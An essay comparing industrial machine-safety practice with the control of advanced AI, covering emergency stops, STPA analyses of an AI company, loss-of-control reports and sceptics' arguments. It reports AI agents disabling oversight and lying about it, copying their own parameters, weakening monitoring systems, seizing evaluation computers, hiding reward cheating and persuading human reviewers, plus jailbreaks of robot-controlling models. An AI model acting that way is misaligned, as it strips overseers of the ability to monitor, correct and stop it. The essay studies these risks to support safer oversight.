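Pressing a hardwired emergency stop opens the contactors and cuts power to the motors, whatever value the robot's software assigns to the action it is taking. Engineers can therefore assess whether the stop is reliable and fast enough without working out the robot's objectives.

Such a stop also works when the person using it is mistaken. If the person errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 5.7 by the robot's own estimate, less than the 7 for acting at once. Engineers accept this loss because the robot's estimate may be wrong. If the action is in fact harmful half the time, acting at once is worth −5, while deferring to the same person is worth +0.5.

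A hardwired stop works only if someone notices the danger soon enough, the robot can safely stand still, and it cannot block the button or talk the operator out of pressing it. Cutting the power to one arm also doesn't stop a model that runs on a distant server and controls other arms.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes between limiting what an AI system can do and shaping its goals. An emergency stop is the first kind of control, and the off-switch game concerns the second. According to Yampolskiy, researchers generally agree that limits on a superintelligent system's abilities would work only temporarily, because it would eventually find a way around them. Engineers rely almost entirely on such limits. They are right to do so for a bolted-down arm, since nobody has suggested how its controller could close an open contactor. The disagreement is about systems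 whose abilities nobody can list in advance.

### Four assumptions of engineering safety

Machine safety works well when engineers can list the hazards, the machine's power is bounded, the protective barriers fail independently, and the controller does not work against those barriers. Engineers seldom need to state these four assumptions. The table summarises how well each one holds for three kinds of system.

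| Assumption | Fixed robot arm | Surgical robot | General-purpose model directing many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards can be listed | Mostly | Partly, because patients differ | Only for each known task |
| Power is bounded | Yes | Yes, but small forces can kill | For each machine, less so for all of them together |
| Barriers are independent | Yes, with careful design | Less so when the surgeon relies on the robot's display | No, if one model serves every machine |
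| Controller does not work against barriers | Reasonable and easy to enforce | Reasonable when a surgeon controls it | Needs evidence |

Engineers can list most of a fixed arm's hazards because it does one job in one place, although injury records show that they often overlooked maintenance when doing so. Surgery is less predictable because arteries vary in position, and a cut that is right in one patient may be fatal in another. A general-purpose model can receive any instruction, including a malicious one. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers got past the safeguards of language models that controlled robots, and warn that this could allow deliberate collisions with people. An attacker might also place a misleading object or sign in the camera's view. Engineers can still list what each machine could physically do, but it is much harder to foresee how several machines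 could cause harm together.

A fixed robot arm is physically limited by its reach, its motors and the load it can carry. Those limits protect everyone outside the fence even if the software is completely wrong. A surgical robot is weak by comparison, but a few newtons in the wrong place can tear an artery, so a limit on force protects the staff better than the patient. If a model directs thousands of machines, each machine still has its physical limits. But the model can also send messages, change software or place orders, and the machines' physical limits don't restrict the effects of those actions.

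Safety barriers are easiest to keep independent on a factory robot arm, where a laser scanner and two contactors can work without the main controller. In robotic surgery, the surgeon is supposed to be one of the barriers, but a surgeon who sees the patient only through the system's camera or navigation screen may be misled by the same fault that misdirects the instrument.

When robots share a model, their mistakes may not be independent at all. Suppose a company has 500 robots, and each makes a dangerous mistake on one day in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, one robot goes wrong about every two days, and staff can deal with it. If the mistakes come from an update that all the robots share, all 500 go wrong on the same day about once every 1,000 days, even though the average number of mistakes is the same. A separate stop on each robot would help greatly, provided that it does not depend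 on the shared model or its network.

Engineers rarely discuss whether a controller might undermine its own safeguards, because conventional controllers cannot. Learned controllers could do so without being hostile. If an arm's training penalises every protective stop, the arm might learn to stack boxes where they hide people from the scanner. Engineers can prevent this by making the arm stop when something blocks the scanner's view, and by leaving protective stops out of the reward. Trials on a handful of organs cannot establish whether an autonomous surgical robot would undermine its safeguards. For a general-purpose model, the evidence has to come from testing how it behaves when a safeguard blocks its goal, and such tests are less reliable if the model recognises them.

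Yampolskiy quotes a message in which the control engineer Chong described the AI problem as one of "controlling controllers" and thought it not very different in principle from textbook control problems. Textbooks do cover worst-case disturbances, such as the worst gust of wind for an aircraft, but the designer has to state how strong the gust can be. Nobody can yet state a similar limit for an AI system that might invent a new way to evade its supervisors.

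Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. Engineers never promise complete safety, so they would accept that no machine can be fully controlled. They would dispute his claim about partial safety because they ask how likely the harm is, which cannot be determined just by showing that perfect control is impossible.

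### STPA of companies that develop AI

Some researchers have applied engineers' methods to the most advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA, a method that searches for unsafe commands and missing feedback, to an imaginary AI company. An AI agent that may not be trustworthy helps the company's researchers and has access to its confidential code. The goal is to prevent theft of that code. The analysis covers the people and organisation around the agent as well as the software.

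Mylius analyses the shutdown command in the same way as the "slow down" command on a robot arm. In one scenario, nothing is broken and the off switch works, but staff who detect an attempted theft delay the shutdown because an important project is unfinished. They tell themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security team has no authority to overrule them.

In another scenario, the software sends the agent a command to erase its memory between tasks, but a bug prevents this and nothing checks whether the memory is gone. The surgical robot RAVEN II had a similar gap in its feedback. In a third scenario, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. This has no close parallel in a factory, because a machine such as a press cannot persuade an inspector.

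Mylius found several causes that an earlier safety argument for the same setup had not made explicit. That argument was only a sketch, so this is a modest result, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He recommends that AI companies publish how they search for hazards and try STPA on a small scale. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in ordinary software. Finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

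Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control inside a company as the point where people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against fault trees because these start from a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also could not calculate probabilities, since no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened.

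Timing was one of the main concerns. Companies have described systems that review an agent's work only after it has finished, so the stop command may come too late. If an agent makes ten changes a minute and the monitor raises an alarm after 30 minutes, the agent has already made 300 changes. Engineers would make the same mistake if they mounted a light curtain so close to a press that a worker's hand could reach the press before it stopped.

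Carlucci and colleagues also examined how safeguards can weaken without any failure. Over several months, a company might grant more exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to detect a problem, and give reviewers more work. Each decision is reasonable, but all come from the same pressure for speed, so the safeguards weaken together. Replacing the model can have the same effect immediately if the safeguards were set up for a less capable one. The published company policies they examined named a person or group with authority to expand an AI's use, but none with authority to reduce it.

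These are plausible warnings rather than observations. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and used language models to suggest many of the scenarios. One of their three methods assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, an assumption they acknowledge fails if an AI system deliberately adapts to avoid monitoring. Mylius showed that STPA can include such behaviour, but analysts still have to think of each scenario. An AI system trying to evade its safeguards would look for the scenarios they missed, whereas an ordinary fault is no more likely to occur there than anywhere else.

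### Could AI escape control now?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with advice from experts from over 30 countries, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. The report uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, so a robot that ignores one stop command would not qualify.

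In one academic account, an AI system undermines control only if it has the ability to do so, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The relevant features of the setting are how critical the equipment is, what the AI can reach, and what it is allowed to do. Process-safety engineers such as Koelemij focus on the same factors when they restrict an AI's authority over a plant.

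The evidence for the first two came mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own parameters to a new server. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in normal use, because the instructions and the setting made it more likely.

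Bengio and colleagues also relied on agents losing track of long tasks, but this is now less reassuring. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that by November 2026, AI systems acceptably completed about 40% of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated the conclusion that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but noted that some systems already used the limited abilities they had. On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). A machine safety engineer would not count a monitor as an independent barrier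 if the software it monitors can edit it.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper about the cleaning robot ten years earlier, gave a much stronger warning in November. He is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them, just as one person could not stop the US military.

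He first argues that training produces reward gaming, in which models seek high scores and increasingly cheat and deceive people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. He cites agents that took over the computers running their own evaluation, and says they followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, though they did not treat people as obstacles or try to gain complete control. He also expects AI to speed up AI research, which would leave less time to correct mistakes.

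Christiano says that no quantitative model exists and that any number is a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the real figure is much lower. According to Infobae, in September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three.

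Christiano's 15%, spread evenly over three years, is about six in a million per hour. The limit for dangerous failures of the packing arm's safety function is about 60 times lower, at one in 10 million hours, and that arm can injure only one or two people at a time. The comparison is loose because Christiano's figure describes an outcome, while the engineers' figure describes the failure of a protection. Still, it shows that calling 15% a high risk is not an exaggeration. The engineers' figure comes from data on parts, but nobody can test Christiano's in the same way.

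Outsiders also lack much of the relevant evidence. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of AI research, but could not publish the results. Engineers would not accept a safety case based on evidence they could not examine, nor would they accept a company's assurance that everything was fine.

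Robots play a secondary part in his argument. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that powerful AI could take control of robots and other infrastructure, carry out cyberattacks and manipulate people. A fixed arm with an independent stop would be little use in a takeover. Mobile robots and drones would be more useful, particularly if their stop commands pass through software that an attacker can change.

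### Reasons for scepticism

Many researchers reject such scenarios. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collected their arguments, mainly to refute them. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the future was too uncertain for concerns about advanced AI to be meaningful, and preferred to work on immediate problems. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, compared studying the safety of human-level AI before anyone understood it to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people mistook progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine with a will of its own.

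Littman's objection was reasonable in 2015, but it is weaker now that researchers can test agents that plan, write software and sometimes interfere with their own supervision. Brooks's objection is a separate one, about will. A system without a will in the human sense can still disable a monitor if its training made that a successful way to finish a task.

Winfield has pointed out that a catastrophe requires every one of a long series of "ifs" to be true. Five conditions with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of 3%, but at 90% each the result is 59%. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the conditions are independent, the same assumption that causes trouble in fault trees. They may not be, because a company under pressure to release a powerful system quickly may also be more likely to give it broad permissions and weak monitoring.

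Other sceptics expect monitoring to detect dangerous behaviour in time, or believe that AI will never develop the abilities such behaviour would require. Bengio and colleagues report both views and attribute much of the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how people will use it. The argument about monitoring is the closest to engineering practice, and researchers can test it by measuring how often monitors miss deliberate attempts to evade them.

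Some people doubt the motives behind AI safety warnings. According to a Gizmodo article cited by Infobae, urgency helps AI safety organisations raise money, but it would be cynical to stop at that explanation. People who write robot standards also have commercial interests, and engineers judge the formulas in those standards by whether they work.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic in 2019. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and thought people would learn from those failures. He estimated about a 90% chance that things would go well by default. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how a future system will fail or how quickly its abilities will grow, so people should prepare for the worst case. Shah's expectation has proved partly right, since smaller failures have come first and companies have studied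 them. Factory robots became safer in much the same way, but each accident harmed only a few people and left others time to change the design.
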